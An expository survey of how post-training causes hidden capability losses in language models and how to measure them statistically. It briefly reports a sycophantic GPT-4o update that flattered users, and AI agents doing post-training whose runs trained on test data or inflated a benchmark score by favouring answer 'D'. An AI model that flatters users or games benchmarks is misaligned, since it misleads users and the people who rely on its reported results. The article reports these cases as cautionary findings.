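Two models with similar averages can have different strengths. *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* (2025) sorts benchmark questions by subject, skill and cultural specificity, and compares pairs of models whose overall accuracies are within five points. The median pair differed by only 1.24 points overall, but the typical absolute difference within categories was 4.5 to 5 points. Some of this gap is noise, because each category has fewer questions than the whole test and taking absolute values keeps chance differences from cancelling out. The paper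 also compares separate models, and two versions of one model that differ by a single dataset would probably be more alike.

### Questions gained and lost inside one benchmark

Gains and losses also cancel inside a single benchmark, because its score is an average over questions. *Forgetting*, F, is the share of all questions that the model got right before a training stage but wrong after it. *Backward transfer*, BT, is the share that went from wrong to right.

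If R is the share of questions that the model got right both times, the score before training is R + F and the score after is R + BT. Subtracting one from the other gives:

change in score = BT − F

On a benchmark of 1,000 questions, a model's score rises by one point whether it gains 10 correct answers and loses none or gains 110 and loses 100. *Beyond the Mean* (Cacioli, 2026) similarly notes that a two-point rise is compatible with several different patterns across questions.

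When questions are interchangeable samples of one skill, such as adding fractions, only the total matters, because a model that loses one correct answer and gains another is about as useful as before. Facts are not interchangeable in this way. Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2026) point out in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* that knowing one US president does not make up for forgetting another. Similarly, someone who relies on a model for a particular kind of legal or medical question does not benefit from an improvement elsewhere.

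*No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (Sheng and Lu, 2026) traces the idea of counting such losses, called "negative flips", to 2021 work on image recognition and language processing. The paper compares five pairs of successive open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Every newer model was more accurate on average, by 4 to 20 points, but each also failed 10 to 17 HumanEval problems and 17 to 40 MBPP problems that its predecessor had solved.

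The models in those tests always output the most probable next token, so random sampling can't explain the flips. But when two tokens are almost equally probable, a small change in a model's weights could change which one ranks first and turn a right answer into a wrong one. A flip therefore doesn't prove that the newer model has lost the skill.

### A correction for lucky guesses

On multiple-choice tests, some answers flip between correct and incorrect because the language model was guessing. Harmon and colleagues estimate how many, using the simple assumption that the model either answers correctly without guessing or picks at random among k options.

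Suppose its score is a, so that it gets a share 1 − a of the questions wrong. A guess is wrong k − 1 times for every time it is right, so the share of questions it gets right by luck is:

lucky answers = (1 − a)/(k − 1)

For such a question to count as forgotten, the model must also get it wrong after training. Multiplying the two shares gives the forgetting expected from chance:

F_chance = (1 − a_before)/(k − 1) × (1 − a_after)

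The corrected figure is F − F_chance, or zero if that is negative. The same reasoning, applied to questions that go from wrong to right, gives an equal amount of chance backward transfer. The correction therefore subtracts the same amount from F and BT, so the net change stays the same unless one of them reaches zero.

Harmon and colleagues give the example of a four-option test on which the score falls from 80% to 70%, with 10% of questions going from right to wrong and none from wrong to right. Lucky answers before training are 0.20/3, or 6.7% of all questions. The model gets 30% of questions wrong after training, so chance forgetting is 6.7% × 0.30, or 2%, and corrected forgetting is 10% − 2%, or 8%. Both the 2025 preprint and the conference version give the answer as "about 6%", which doesn't match their formula.

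### Forgetting at different stages of training

Harmon and colleagues applied these measures to nearly 30 pairs of models, each consisting of a starting model and a later version of it. They tested each pair on the same questions, which they divided into close to 100 subjects. The main text gives the number of benchmarks as 12, but the appendix lists 18. They call forgetting low if it affects less than 10% of questions, moderate from 10% to 20%, and high above 20%.

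The table gives corrected figures for nine of the models, as percentages of all questions:

| Training | Model | Forgetting | Backward transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Further pretraining on code | Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 7.6 | 6.2 |
| Further pretraining on mathematics | Qwen2.5-Math 7B | 12.9 | 6.3 |
| Instruction tuning | Qwen2.5 Instruct 7B | 8.2 | 11.0 |
| Instruction tuning | Qwen2.5-Coder Instruct 14B | 8.9 | 8.6 |
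| Reasoning training of a base model | R1-Distill-Qwen 7B | 8.7 | 14.3 |
| Reasoning training of an instruction-tuned model, little data | s1.1 7B | 7.7 | 9.1 |
| The same, much data from several fields | OpenThinker3 7B | 8.4 | 9.7 |
| The same, much data, code only | Nemotron Code Reasoning 7B | 17.7 | 6.7 |
| The same, much data, mathematics only | OpenMath2 8B | 28.8 | 4.2 |

After instruction tuning, the 14-billion-parameter coding model lost 8.9% of questions and gained 8.6%, so its overall score hardly changed. This average concealed large changes in some categories. On multiple-choice mathematics, the model lost 6.2% of questions and gained 17.5%. In the culture category, it lost 16.6% and gained 2.8%.

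Other instruction-tuned models similarly gained in mathematics and lost in culture and general knowledge. The culture category contains only two tasks, one about sports and one about recommending films, so its result is narrower than the name suggests. Larger models generally forgot less. For the Qwen2.5 coding models, forgetting during instruction tuning fell from 13.0% at 3 billion parameters to 8.4% at 32 billion.

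Further pretraining on code or mathematics caused low to moderate forgetting and few gains in other areas. Training a base model to reason at length caused about as much forgetting as instruction tuning, but larger gains. R1-Distill-Qwen 7B gained 50.5% of the questions that require a written mathematical answer and forgot 20.1% of the knowledge questions. Harmon and colleagues think much of the gain at this stage comes from better instruction following, since base models often have knowledge that their answers don't show.

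The effects of reasoning training on models that could already follow instructions depended more on the data. Small datasets caused little forgetting and, outside mathematics, few gains. Results with large datasets varied widely, and the team found no single factor that explained them. Models trained on several fields tended to forget less than models trained only on code or mathematics. Supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning did not differ consistently. These comparisons use models from different developers, with different starting points and amounts of data, so they are weaker evidence about causes than an ablation would be.

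The team also tried to undo forgetting by averaging a model's weights from before and after training, but this did not work reliably. It slightly improved one model whose weights had barely changed and seriously damaged OpenThinker3, which often repeated the same words without reaching an answer.

Harmon and colleagues found less forgetting overall than they had expected from research on continual learning, which studies networks that learn tasks one after another. They rate seven of the ten earlier studies they list as showing high forgetting. They attribute the lower forgetting in their own results to differences between those experiments and the way developers actually post-train models. However, the ratings are not strictly comparable. They rate forgetting in one earlier study as "high" for a fall of about 10% on MMLU, which is on the border between low and moderate on the scale they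 use for their own results.

### Flips without forgetting

A question can also flip from right to wrong when the model still has the knowledge to answer it. After training on code, for example, some models put the right answer inside a program, where an automatic grader failed to find it. When Harmon and colleagues tested base models without worked examples in the prompt, the code-trained ones appeared to lose far more knowledge than they did with examples. The team regraded answers with another language model to catch such errors, which shrank some extreme results but left the general pattern unchanged. They acknowledge that their measure can reflect a failure to retrieve knowledge as well as a loss of it. That distinction matters to a developer deciding how to fix the problem, though it may not matter much to a user who gets an unusable answer.

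Random variation in the answers is harder to rule out. Harmon and colleagues sampled each answer from their models, so even an unchanged model would get some questions right on one try and wrong on the next. They repeated every test with at least three random seeds, and the totals usually agreed to within half a point. But every repeat includes chance flips, so averaging over repeats gives a more precise value for F without removing the part that comes from chance.

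The guessing correction removes only some of the apparent forgetting caused by guessing. Suppose an unchanged model takes a four-option test twice, scores 80% each time, and guesses whenever it doesn't know the answer. It gets 20% of questions wrong and guesses 6.7% correctly, so it doesn't know the answers to 26.7%. For each of those questions, the chance of guessing right the first time and wrong the second is 1/4 × 3/4, so 5% of all questions look forgotten without any training. The formula subtracts only 6.7% × 0.20, or 1.3%, which leaves 3.7%. It subtracts too little because it applies the overall 20% error rate to questions the model guessed correctly, when a model that is still guessing will get 75% of them wrong.

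Real models are probably more consistent than this. A further round of reinforcement learning seems to have changed INTELLECT-2, a 32-billion-parameter model, very little. Its corrected forgetting was 1.3% and its backward transfer 1.4%, which is roughly how much apparent change remains when a model has barely changed. A weaker model that guesses more often than INTELLECT-2, which is strong, would probably show more.

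Harmon and colleagues also counted only the questions on which two seeds agreed both before and after training. The results correlated closely with the corrected figures and showed the same overall trends. Forgetting of 18% or 29%, as in the models trained only on code or mathematics, is therefore very unlikely to be mostly due to chance. A figure of 3% or 4% is much less certain. A developer who sees a change that small after adding a dataset should first have the old model answer the same questions twice and count how many answers flip.

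## Losses in abilities that common test suites leave out

In *CapTrack*, Thede, Winzeck and colleagues (2026) trained an 80-billion-parameter Qwen model further on legal data. Its score rose by 0.4% on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, and by 0.7% on IFEval. But it fell by 16.4% on tests in languages other than English, a loss that a team running only MMLU-Pro and IFEval would have missed.

These percentages are relative changes, so a 16.4% fall from a score of 50 would be 8.2 points. The training also did little to improve the skill it targeted. The model's score on LegalBench, a collection of legal reasoning tasks, changed by between −0.8% and +0.1%, depending on the training method.

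Better statistics would not have helped a team with only those two benchmarks. Suppose two models give identical answers to every question in a suite, but one has lost much of its German. Any calculation on those answers gives the same result for both models. Adding more English questions makes the estimate of the English score more precise but does not test German.

Changes in one ability usually don't closely track changes in another, so a stable IFEval score is weak evidence about most other abilities. Thede and colleagues compared the changes in each pair of abilities across their trained models. On a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 or −1 a perfect one, the median strength of the correlation was 0.21, and only 5% of pairs were strongly correlated.

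In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. No test in the release process measured sycophancy, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The company's test scores generally looked good, the few users who tried the update early seemed to like it, and each change in the update had looked beneficial separately. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but the company released the update anyway because of these good results. OpenAI began withdrawing it three days later.

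### Three groups of abilities

CapTrack is a test suite for finding such changes. Thede and colleagues sort a model's abilities into three groups:

| Group | What it includes | Examples of tests |
|---|---|---|
| What the model can do when prompted well | Knowledge, reasoning, use of information in the prompt, sticking to evidence, coping with rewording and other languages | MMLU-Pro, MATH, reworded GSM8K problems, school mathematics in ten languages |
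| What it does by default | Willingness to answer, completeness, length and formatting | Harmful requests, requests for explanations, open-ended chat |
| How it carries out instructions | Following constraints, output format, tool use, consistency across turns, long documents, citations | IFEval, answers in a fixed data format, follow-up questions |

The suite draws on 28 existing benchmarks, some of them adapted. For example, the team had a language model reword GSM8K problems, and separately required answers to the original problems in a strict data format. The same problems can then test mathematics, tolerance for rewording and the ability to follow a format. A language model scores 14 of the 52 measures. Using other models as judges changed the results little compared with the effects of training.

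Earlier research on forgetting after training concentrated on knowledge. Thede and colleagues list 13 such studies, none of which tested tool use, citations, long inputs or consistency across turns. They use "forgetting" for any harmful drift in a model's behaviour, which covers much more than questions the model used to answer correctly and now gets wrong.

### Supervised fine-tuning and preference tuning compared

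The team tested seven released models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families, with 4 to 80 billion parameters. They trained each on legal or medical data, using supervised fine-tuning (which they call instruction fine-tuning), DPO, or one followed by the other. Supervised fine-tuning used 60,000 examples, half of them general. DPO used 126,000 answer pairs, 60% of them general.

The researchers evaluated each model three times with different seeds and averaged the results. The models always output the most probable next token, so the repeats would differ little, and these repeats do not measure variation between training runs.

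Supervised fine-tuning caused the largest losses in all three groups of abilities and in both fields. Because supervised fine-tuning and DPO had used different amounts of data, Thede and colleagues compared the two again with the same number of examples, share of specialist data, learning rate and batch size. The average drift was −12.66% for supervised fine-tuning and −2.71% for DPO, close to DPO's −2.43% in the main experiments. They attribute DPO's smaller drift to its training objective, which keeps the model close to a frozen reference. No comparison can match the data completely, because supervised fine-tuning learns from single answers and DPO learns from pairs.

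In the main legal experiments, DPO improved LegalBench scores more than supervised fine-tuning did for five of the seven models, so its smaller losses do not seem to come from learning less. But DPO made the Llama models 7.1% worse at refusing unsafe requests and the Qwen models 1.1% worse. Safety scores also fell after DPO in Tülu 3.

Applying DPO after supervised fine-tuning reversed some of the losses. In the Llama models, the loss in instruction following shrank from 13.5% to 1.7%. Thede and colleagues caution that a recovered score might reflect padding or rigid response patterns instead of a restored ability. They also tried reinforcement learning on three medium-sized models and found an average drift of about −4%, with larger losses in instruction following and output format for the Llama model.

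### Differences between model families and datasets

The same legal training affected the three model families very differently. The table gives relative changes after supervised fine-tuning, averaged over model sizes:

| Measure | Llama | Gemma | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer length | −35.8% | −39.3% | −3.4% |
| Use of formatting, such as bullets and tables | −41.3% | −46.5% | −6.9% |
| Completeness of answers | −14.1% | −18.5% | −0.9% |
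| Instruction following | −13.5% | −2.9% | −2.1% |

Qwen looks the most stable, but languages other than English were a weak point for both Qwen and Llama. Multilingual scores fell by up to 29.4% in the Llama models and hardly changed in Gemma. Gemma lost 11.3% on knowledge and skills, mostly in mathematics and code. A test suite that detects the main losses in one model family could therefore miss the main losses in another. Larger models were not consistently more stable, although smaller models lost more accuracy in citing sources.

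These comparisons between model families are less certain because they use relative changes, which make a family with high starting scores look more stable. One small Gemma model improved by 349.8% on a medical test, which was possible only because its starting score was very low.

To test whether the losses came from legal data being narrow, Thede and colleagues instead trained the medium-sized models on general data from Tülu 3, using samples the same size as the legal mixtures. This did not reliably reduce losses. Losses were slightly larger in mathematics, reasoning and instruction following, but smaller on reworded prompts and output format. Removing the general half of the legal mixture also had mixed effects.

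This result seems to conflict with the usual advice to mix in general data, possibly because the models had already been through their developers' own post-training. Tülu 3 may be broad, but its answers differ in style and content from the data originally used to train Qwen, Llama and Gemma. A developer who still has the original data could get better results by mixing some of it back in, but this experiment did not test that. In the team's experiments, weight averaging and restricted updates reduced the losses but also reduced the gain in legal skill.

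### When a change counts as a loss

Someone checking a filing deadline may prefer a shorter answer, but someone trying to understand a contract may not. Thede and colleagues therefore do not treat every change in default behaviour as harmful, and leave developers to judge each change by the model's intended use.

A useful check is to ask the model explicitly for a detailed answer. If the answer is good, the model still has the ability, and an instruction in the prompt may fix the problem. Thede and colleagues found that many models whose default behaviour had changed a lot still performed well when given a suitable prompt.

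CapTrack's completeness score is the share of key claims in a reference answer that also appear in the model's answer. This score fell substantially in the Llama and Gemma models, whose answers had become more than a third shorter. Together, these results suggest that the models dropped useful content as well as padding, though the tests for length and completeness use different prompts.

For some measures, it is unclear whether a higher or lower score is better. CapTrack tested incomplete requests by cutting off the end of long prompts, which removed the question, and counting how often the model attempted an answer instead of refusing. After supervised fine-tuning on legal data, this rate fell by 54.9% in the Gemma models. CapTrack classes any fall of more than 20% as catastrophic, but refusing may be the correct response when the question is missing.

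Length limits can also damage skills that seem unrelated to style. In April 2026, Anthropic told its coding assistant, Claude Code, to write less and to keep final responses to 100 words or fewer. InfoQ (2026) reports that weeks of internal testing had found no losses, but broader tests after users complained showed a 3% drop in quality for two models. The company withdrew the instruction after four days. The instruction was in the prompt, but training on a dataset full of short answers could plausibly do similar harm.

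### Unintended losses in models trained by AI agents

Targeted training can damage abilities far from its target, and it does not always improve the target. In *MMPostTrainBench*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked AI agents to do the post-training. Each agent started with the same 30-billion-parameter Qwen model, which accepts text, images, audio and video, and had eight GPUs and up to 24 hours to improve the model's score on one benchmark. Six agents each made three independent runs on each of eight benchmarks.

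Of the 48 average scores, 25 were below the starting model's score. That is close to an even split, and ten of the 25 were less than half a point below, so much of the training probably had little effect on its target. The worst average, on a video benchmark, was 11 points below. Runs that an audit flagged for problems such as training on test data were counted as no change in these averages.

Liu and colleagues also chose in advance two non-target tests from other categories for each target. Of the 96 non-target scores, 53 fell, 41 rose and two stayed the same. Nine of the drops and four of the gains were larger than five points. All four of those gains were on JointAVBench, a test of combined audio and video understanding where "D" is the right answer to 91.58% of the questions. A model can score higher on it by choosing "D" more often, so the gains may not reflect any improvement in understanding.

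The agent running on Qwen 3.8 Omni Flash raised the model's image reasoning score from 41.9 to 44.7, but the model lost 9.9 points on audio reasoning. In one run, the agent running on Gemini 3.8 Flash raised the JointAVBench score from 59.9 to 71.3, which would look like a success on its own, but the model lost 29.9 points on image reasoning. The audit flagged this run, and the model answered "D" to about two thirds of the JointAVBench questions.

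Each non-target score comes from a single training run, so the smaller changes are weak evidence. For example, all six models trained to repair software lost between 0.2 and 1.0 points on an audio test, but all six comparisons use the same starting model, whose score on that test may have been slightly high by chance.

### Coding models and other coding tasks

Even a test of a closely related skill can reveal losses. *Don't Claim Benchmark-Oriented Optimization Improves General Coding Capability* (Shibaev, Kudrevskaia and colleagues, 2026), a position paper at the ICML machine learning conference, examines seven public models trained on records of agents repairing software. The models' developers wanted to improve scores on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 repair tasks from 12 software projects. Almost half of the tasks come from one project, the web framework Django.

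Shibaev and colleagues made three new tests from Django's code, each with 359 problems. They asked models to write a missing function from its description, to finish a half-written function, or to find and repair a broken one. If training had improved general coding skill, it should have helped on other tasks in such a familiar project. They also ran LiveCodeBench, which consists of self-contained programming problems. The table gives the change from each model's starting version, in points:

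| Model | SWE-bench Verified | Writing | Finishing | Repairing | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenHands LM 32B | +30.2 | +2.5 | −11.4 | −33.4 | −2.3 |
| Skywork-SWE | +31.0 | +4.7 | −2.5 | −5.6 | −0.9 |
| SWE-agent-LM-32B | +33.2 | +2.5 | −5.0 | −7.2 | −2.9 |
| R2EGym-32B-Agent | +27.4 | +3.3 | −2.0 | −6.7 | +1.5 |
| R2EGym-7B-Agent | +17.2 | +2.0 | −9.8 | −2.8 | +2.1 |
| SWE-agent-LM-7B | +13.4 | −47.1 | −48.8 | −16.2 | −8.5 |
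| DeepSWE-Preview | +19.2 | +0.3 | +0.8 | +4.5 | −0.9 |

Of the 28 scores on the other four tests, 18 fell and ten rose. Repair is the Django task most like SWE-bench, yet six of the seven models got worse at it. Shibaev and colleagues evaluated each model once and warn against reading much into small changes. They conclude that the training brought little or no improvement on other coding tasks, with occasional losses.

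The team found a similar result in its own experiments, when it trained two models on each Django task separately. The target score rose by 5 to 23 points every time, but of the 18 scores on other tasks, 13 fell and five rose. Training the larger model to finish functions raised its score on that task by 14.5 points but lowered its repair score by 22.8.

Some of these losses are formatting errors. In 47.2% of the Django problems that the seven public models had previously solved but then got wrong, the grader couldn't read the output or the indentation was faulty. For instance, SWE-agent-LM-7B often wrapped its code in the kind of tags that agent software uses. In the other 52.8%, the code had more substantial errors.

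The measured effect of training can also depend on whether a model is tested with agent software. Without it, SWE-agent-LM-7B scored 5.9 on writing functions, 47 points below its starting version's 52.9. When both models used agent software with a limit of ten steps, the trained model scored 24.5 and the starting version scored zero. The training taught the model to work as an agent but made it worse at answering directly, so whether it helped depends on how people will use the model.

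### Choosing tests for unintended change

A test suite can sensibly start with what users do and what the existing training data is meant to support. For example, Tülu 3's training data includes multilingual prompts, so its suite should include tests in several languages. The suite should also test some skills that no one is trying to improve.

Many of the remaining tests can reuse familiar questions, for example by translating mathematics problems, rewording them, or requiring the answer in a fixed format. Long conversations need their own tests because single questions may not reveal the losses. After supervised fine-tuning on legal data, CapTrack's score for keeping to earlier instructions and commitments fell by 16.6% in the Llama models and 10.2% in Gemma. Losses in tool use also appeared mainly in tasks with several turns. Refusal tests need both harmful requests that the model should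 decline and harmless ones that it should answer.

Some prompts should combine the new skill with an old one, such as a legal question that asks for an answer in Spanish under 50 words. *SFT-as-Context Mitigates Forgetting in Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) points out that losing either ability can spoil the whole response. In its experiments, supervised fine-tuning lowered general capability scores by 33.2 points on average, and a hard instruction-following score fell from 50.1% to 21.3%.

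A test must also be able to detect the loss it is meant to find. *From Leniency to Suspicion* (2026), which examines how training changes whom a fact-checking model believes, describes models that answered in the right format but couldn't tell true statements from false ones. Their results still looked like plausible effects of training. The paper recommends including a case with a known effect, to confirm that the test detects it, and choosing the analysis before seeing the data. For default behaviour, that includes deciding whether a shorter answer or an extra refusal counts as a loss.

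*A Survey on RLOps for Large Language Models* (2026) adds privacy and the usefulness of a model's visible reasoning to the things that need separate checks, since a model can pass one kind of audit and fail another. Other changes are too odd for anyone to plan a test for them. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that the company's models mentioned goblins increasingly often because training for an optional "Nerdy" personality had rewarded metaphors about creatures. The habit then spread to answers without that personality. Complaints from users and staff, rather than a falling test score, revealed the problem.

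Comparing the old and new models' answers directly can find some of these unexpected losses. *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (2026) presents a method that searches for differences without a fixed list of behaviours, then tests them statistically to limit false discoveries. It recovered changes that the researchers had deliberately introduced. The method still depends on the choice of prompts. For example, comparing English answers won't reveal a loss in German.

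Broader testing takes time and computing power, and every added test is another chance of a false alarm. Twenty independent tests, each with a 5% false alarm rate, will produce at least one false alarm about 64% of the time. Shibaev and colleagues suggest using single benchmarks for quick decisions during development and broader suites to support claims about general ability. A team could similarly run a small suite on every dataset it tries and save the full suite for the few models it might release.

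## Noise from the questions and the sampled answers

How often a benchmark raises a false alarm depends on how much its scores vary by chance. Some of that variation, called data noise, comes from which questions the benchmark happens to include. The rest, called prediction noise, comes from the model, which can answer the same question correctly on one try and wrongly on the next. Asking the model each question several times reduces prediction noise but not data noise.

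Miller brought this distinction into language model testing in 2024. Wang later gave the two parts these names and measured them across many benchmarks and models.

### How the variance of a score divides

Suppose a model answers question i correctly with probability p_i, and p̄ is the average of these probabilities over all questions. The variance is the square of the standard deviation. For one answer to a randomly chosen question, graded 1 or 0, it equals p̄(1 − p̄), and it divides into two parts:

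p̄(1 − p̄) = mean of (p_i − p̄)² + mean of p_i(1 − p_i)

total variance = data variance + prediction variance

The data variance measures how much the questions differ in difficulty for this model. The prediction variance measures how unpredictable the model's answers are once the question is fixed. The equation holds because the data variance is the mean of p_i² minus p̄², and the prediction variance is p̄ minus the mean of p_i². Adding them cancels the mean of p_i² and leaves p̄ − p̄².

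This is a special case of the law of total variance, which holds for any kind of score:

Var(A) = Var_x(E[A | x]) + E_x(Var[A | x])

A is the model's score on question x, and E[A | x] is its average score over many answers to that question. A subscript x means that a variance or an average is taken over questions.

Two models with the same score can have different mixtures of noise. A model that always answers half the questions correctly and always fails the other half has a data variance of 0.25 and a prediction variance of zero. Another model has an even chance on every question, so its data variance is zero and its prediction variance is 0.25. Both score about 50% with the same standard error, but averaging over repeated runs of the test would reduce that error only for the second model.

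Real tests differ in this way too. *New Report* (2026), from the US standards agency NIST, describes two tasks from BBH on which a group of models averaged about 83%. One task has questions about simple tables of data, and the other involves judging whether a logical argument is valid. On the table task, the models were more consistent on each question, but their success varied more from one question to another.

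### Asking each question more than once

If a model answers each of N questions K times and the team averages the results, the variance of the benchmark score becomes:

variance of the score = (data variance + prediction variance / K) / N

Adding questions reduces both the data variance and the prediction variance, but adding answers per question reduces only the prediction variance. Miller gives an example in which the probabilities p_i are spread evenly between 0 and 1, which makes the data variance 1/12 and the prediction variance 1/6. Two answers per question cut the total variance by a third, four cut it by half, and more answers can't cut it by more than two thirds. On a test the size of HumanEval, with 164 problems, the standard error would fall from 3.9 points with one answer to 2.8 with four, and more answers could not bring it below 2.3.

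For multiple-choice tests without written reasoning, the team can score each question by the probability that the model gives to the correct option. This removes the prediction noise completely without sampling extra answers.

Miller advises against reducing prediction variance by lowering the temperature, the setting that controls how randomly a model picks each token. Suppose a model's chances of being right on a set of true-or-false questions are spread evenly between 0 and 1. At temperature zero it always picks the more probable option, so every chance above one half becomes 1 and every chance below becomes 0. The prediction variance disappears, but the data variance triples from 1/12 to 1/4. The total variance stays the same, and averaging repeated answers to each question can no longer reduce it.

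A lower temperature can also change the score itself. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, ran three coding models with two kinds of agent software on SWE-bench Verified, ten times in each setting. With one kind of software, DeepSWE-Preview solved an average of 31.4% of the tasks at temperature 1 and 20.4% at temperature zero. The results still varied between runs at temperature zero. Tiny numerical differences in how the hardware processes a request can change a token, and an agent that takes one different step early on may end up with a different solution. The best and worst of the ten runs in each setting differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points.

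### Comparing two models on the same questions

A team deciding whether to keep a dataset cares about the difference between two models. If the models answer separate samples of questions, the variances of their scores add up. If they answer the same questions, some of the noise cancels:

Var(A − B) = Var(A) + Var(B) − 2 Cov(A, B)

The covariance Cov(A, B) is positive when the two models tend to succeed and fail on the same questions. Wang compares this to school exams. If one student scores 50% on this year's exam and another scores 60% on last year's, last year's exam may have been easier. If both took the same exam, a difference in exam difficulty can't explain the gap.

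For answers graded right or wrong, the calculation needs only the questions on which the models disagree. If q_A is the share that only model A gets right and q_B the share that only model B gets right, the variance for one question is:

Var(A − B) = q_A + q_B − (q_A − q_B)²

Suppose a model scores about 80% on 1,000 questions before and after the team adds a dataset. An unpaired calculation gives a standard error of 1.8 points for the difference. If the two versions disagree on 100 of the questions, the paired standard error is about 1.0 point, and if they disagree on only 40, it is about 0.6. Pairing requires no extra evaluation runs, but the team must save the result for every question as well as the two scores.

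Pairing pays most when the models are similar, because they find the same questions hard. It can't remove prediction noise, since an unlucky answer from one model has no connection with an unlucky answer from the other. Dividing the paired variance as before makes this clear:

Var(A − B) = Var_x(p_A − p_B) + mean of p_A(1 − p_A) + mean of p_B(1 − p_B)

p_A and p_B are the two models' chances of success on the same question. The first term is the paired data variance, which is close to zero if the new dataset barely changes which questions are hard. Almost all the remaining noise then comes from the sampled answers, and averaging can reduce it. Pairing and averaging together therefore achieve much more than either alone.

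### How large a difference HumanEval can detect

Wang works this out for HumanEval and two models that score about 50%, which gives each a total variance of 0.25 per problem. Wang proposes a simple model of question difficulty in which the chances of success follow a Beta distribution with parameters p̄ and 1 − p̄, so many questions have a chance near 0 or 1 and fewer fall in the middle. This implies that data variance and prediction variance each make up half of a model's total variance, or 0.125 each at a score of 50%.

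Those figures are enough to reproduce the first three rows of Wang's results. The last row depends on how similar the models are, so its variance is calculated from Wang's standard errors. A difference counts as significant here if it exceeds 1.96 standard errors.

| Comparison | Variance of the difference, per problem | Standard error | Difference needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unpaired, one answer each | 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.50 | 5.5 points | 11 points |
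| Unpaired, many answers averaged | 0.125 + 0.125 = 0.25 | 3.9 points | 8 points |
| Paired, one answer each | 0.125 + 0.125 = 0.25 | 3.9 points | 8 points |
| Paired, many answers averaged | about 0.02 to 0.07 | 1 to 2 points | 2 to 4 points |

Averaging removes the prediction variance in the second row, and pairing removes the data variance in the third. The thresholds correspond to about 18, 13, and 3 to 7 problems.

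In the Olmo 3 experiments, instruction-following persona data lowered the HumanEval score from 35.4 to 25.0. At scores in that range, the threshold is about 10 points for an unpaired comparison and 7 for a paired one, so this 10.4-point loss is larger than noise from the questions and sampled answers would usually produce. The 6.7-point loss with chat data falls just short of the paired threshold. Neither threshold accounts for differences between training runs or for the number of datasets the team tried.

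Wang's example from SWE-bench Verified shows the benefit of pairing and averaging on real models. Wang compared the scores of two models, A and B, on the 500 tasks as they were trained from the same checkpoint. B scored higher than A throughout. To check whether this could be luck, Wang used a bootstrap, which repeatedly draws 500 tasks at random from the original 500, allowing repeats, and recalculates the scores each time. In the unpaired version, A scored higher in many of the draws, so the difference looked meaningless.

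The paired version gave a z-score (the difference divided by its standard error) of 1.7, below the usual threshold of 1.96. Averaging each task's results over five consecutive checkpoints raised the z-score to 3.5, which chance alone would produce about once in 2,000 comparisons.

The increase is about what we would expect, because the data standard error in this comparison was only about a sixth of the prediction standard error. Averaging five answers should therefore roughly double the z-score, to about 3.6. However, the five checkpoints are slightly different models, so the result applies to a period of training more than to any single version.

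### Patterns across many pairs of models

Wang repeated these measurements on more than 100,000 pairs of models and found two patterns. The first is that total noise is easy to predict from accuracy. On most benchmarks, the paired standard error of a difference is close to the ordinary standard error of one model's score:

SE(A − B) ≈ SE(A) = sqrt(p̄(1 − p̄)/N)

If two models have the same chance of success on each question, pairing removes all the data variance. Under the Beta distribution, each model still contributes a prediction variance of p̄(1 − p̄)/2, for a total of p̄(1 − p̄), which is the same as the per-question variance of one model's score. The one-model standard errors, such as 3.9 points for HumanEval and 0.7 for MATH at a score of 50%, are therefore also reasonable guesses for the standard error of a paired difference with one answer per question. Readers can apply this rule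 to scores published without error bars.

Second, paired prediction noise usually exceeds paired data noise. On MATH500, a 500-problem version of MATH, the data standard error was typically less than half the prediction standard error, even for models trained separately. Wang suggests that similar questions are hard for different language models because developers train the models on similar data with similar methods. Two versions of one model whose training differs by a single dataset should be even more alike, so sampling more answers per question can probably reduce most of the noise in an ablation.

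Low temperature is the clearest exception. On CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about short programs, prediction noise was larger at temperature 0.8 and data noise was larger at 0.2, while the total hardly changed. A team that tests at low temperature may therefore gain little from sampling repeated answers. The rule for total noise also fails on multiple-choice tests such as MMLU when models score close to random guessing. The questions they get right then have little overlap beyond chance, so pairing removes almost no noise and the standard error of the difference is up to 1.4 times what the rule predicts.

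Some exceptions come from the way a system produces its answers. Two results from SWE-Fixer, a system for repairing software, did not fit the usual curve on SWE-bench Verified because the system used a fixed filter instead of drawing a fresh sample from the model. Llama models gave more repeatable answers than expected when run with one common program, probably because of faulty settings. All of Wang's data come from tests with right and wrong answers, so the patterns may not hold for open-ended chat.

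With enough averaging, even a trivial difference becomes statistically significant, so a team still has to decide how large a difference matters. Wang imagines 100 true-or-false questions, each of which model A answers correctly 60% of the time and model B 61%. With one answer per question, the standard error of the difference is about 7 points, so the models look the same. With thousands of answers per question, B is certainly better on these questions. But if each model answers each question many times and submits its most common answer, both score 100%.

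A higher average can hide a loss that matters to some users. Suppose model A has a 10% chance of solving each problem on each attempt, while model B always solves the same half of the problems and never the rest. B has the higher average, at 50%. But if a program can check the answers, as with formal proofs, A will eventually solve every problem through repeated attempts, while B will stay at half. Wang notes that post-training can reduce the variety of a model's answers in this way.

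### What repeated test runs leave out

Developers who report noise often measure it by running the same test several times. For Olmo 3, Ettinger and colleagues ran their suite three times on each of 14 models, calculated the standard deviation of each model's scores, and averaged the results:

| Benchmark | Standard deviation across runs, in points |
|---|---|
| GPQA | 1.48 |
| AlpacaEval | 1.24 |
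| IFEval | 0.88 |
| ZebraLogic | 0.56 |
| AIME 2024 (32 answers per question) | 0.54 |
| HumanEval+ | 0.46 |
| BBH | 0.39 |
| LiveCodeBench (10 answers per question) | 0.29 |
| MATH | 0.25 |
| MMLU | 0.22 |
| PopQA | 0.16 |

The difference between two single runs has a standard deviation √2 times that of one run, so two runs of the same model on GPQA typically differ by about 2 points. The 32-billion-parameter model's GPQA score fell by less than that during the extra reinforcement learning, from 58.1 to 56.7. Its AlpacaEval score fell by 5.1 points, well above the typical difference of about 1.8 points that the same calculation gives for AlpacaEval.

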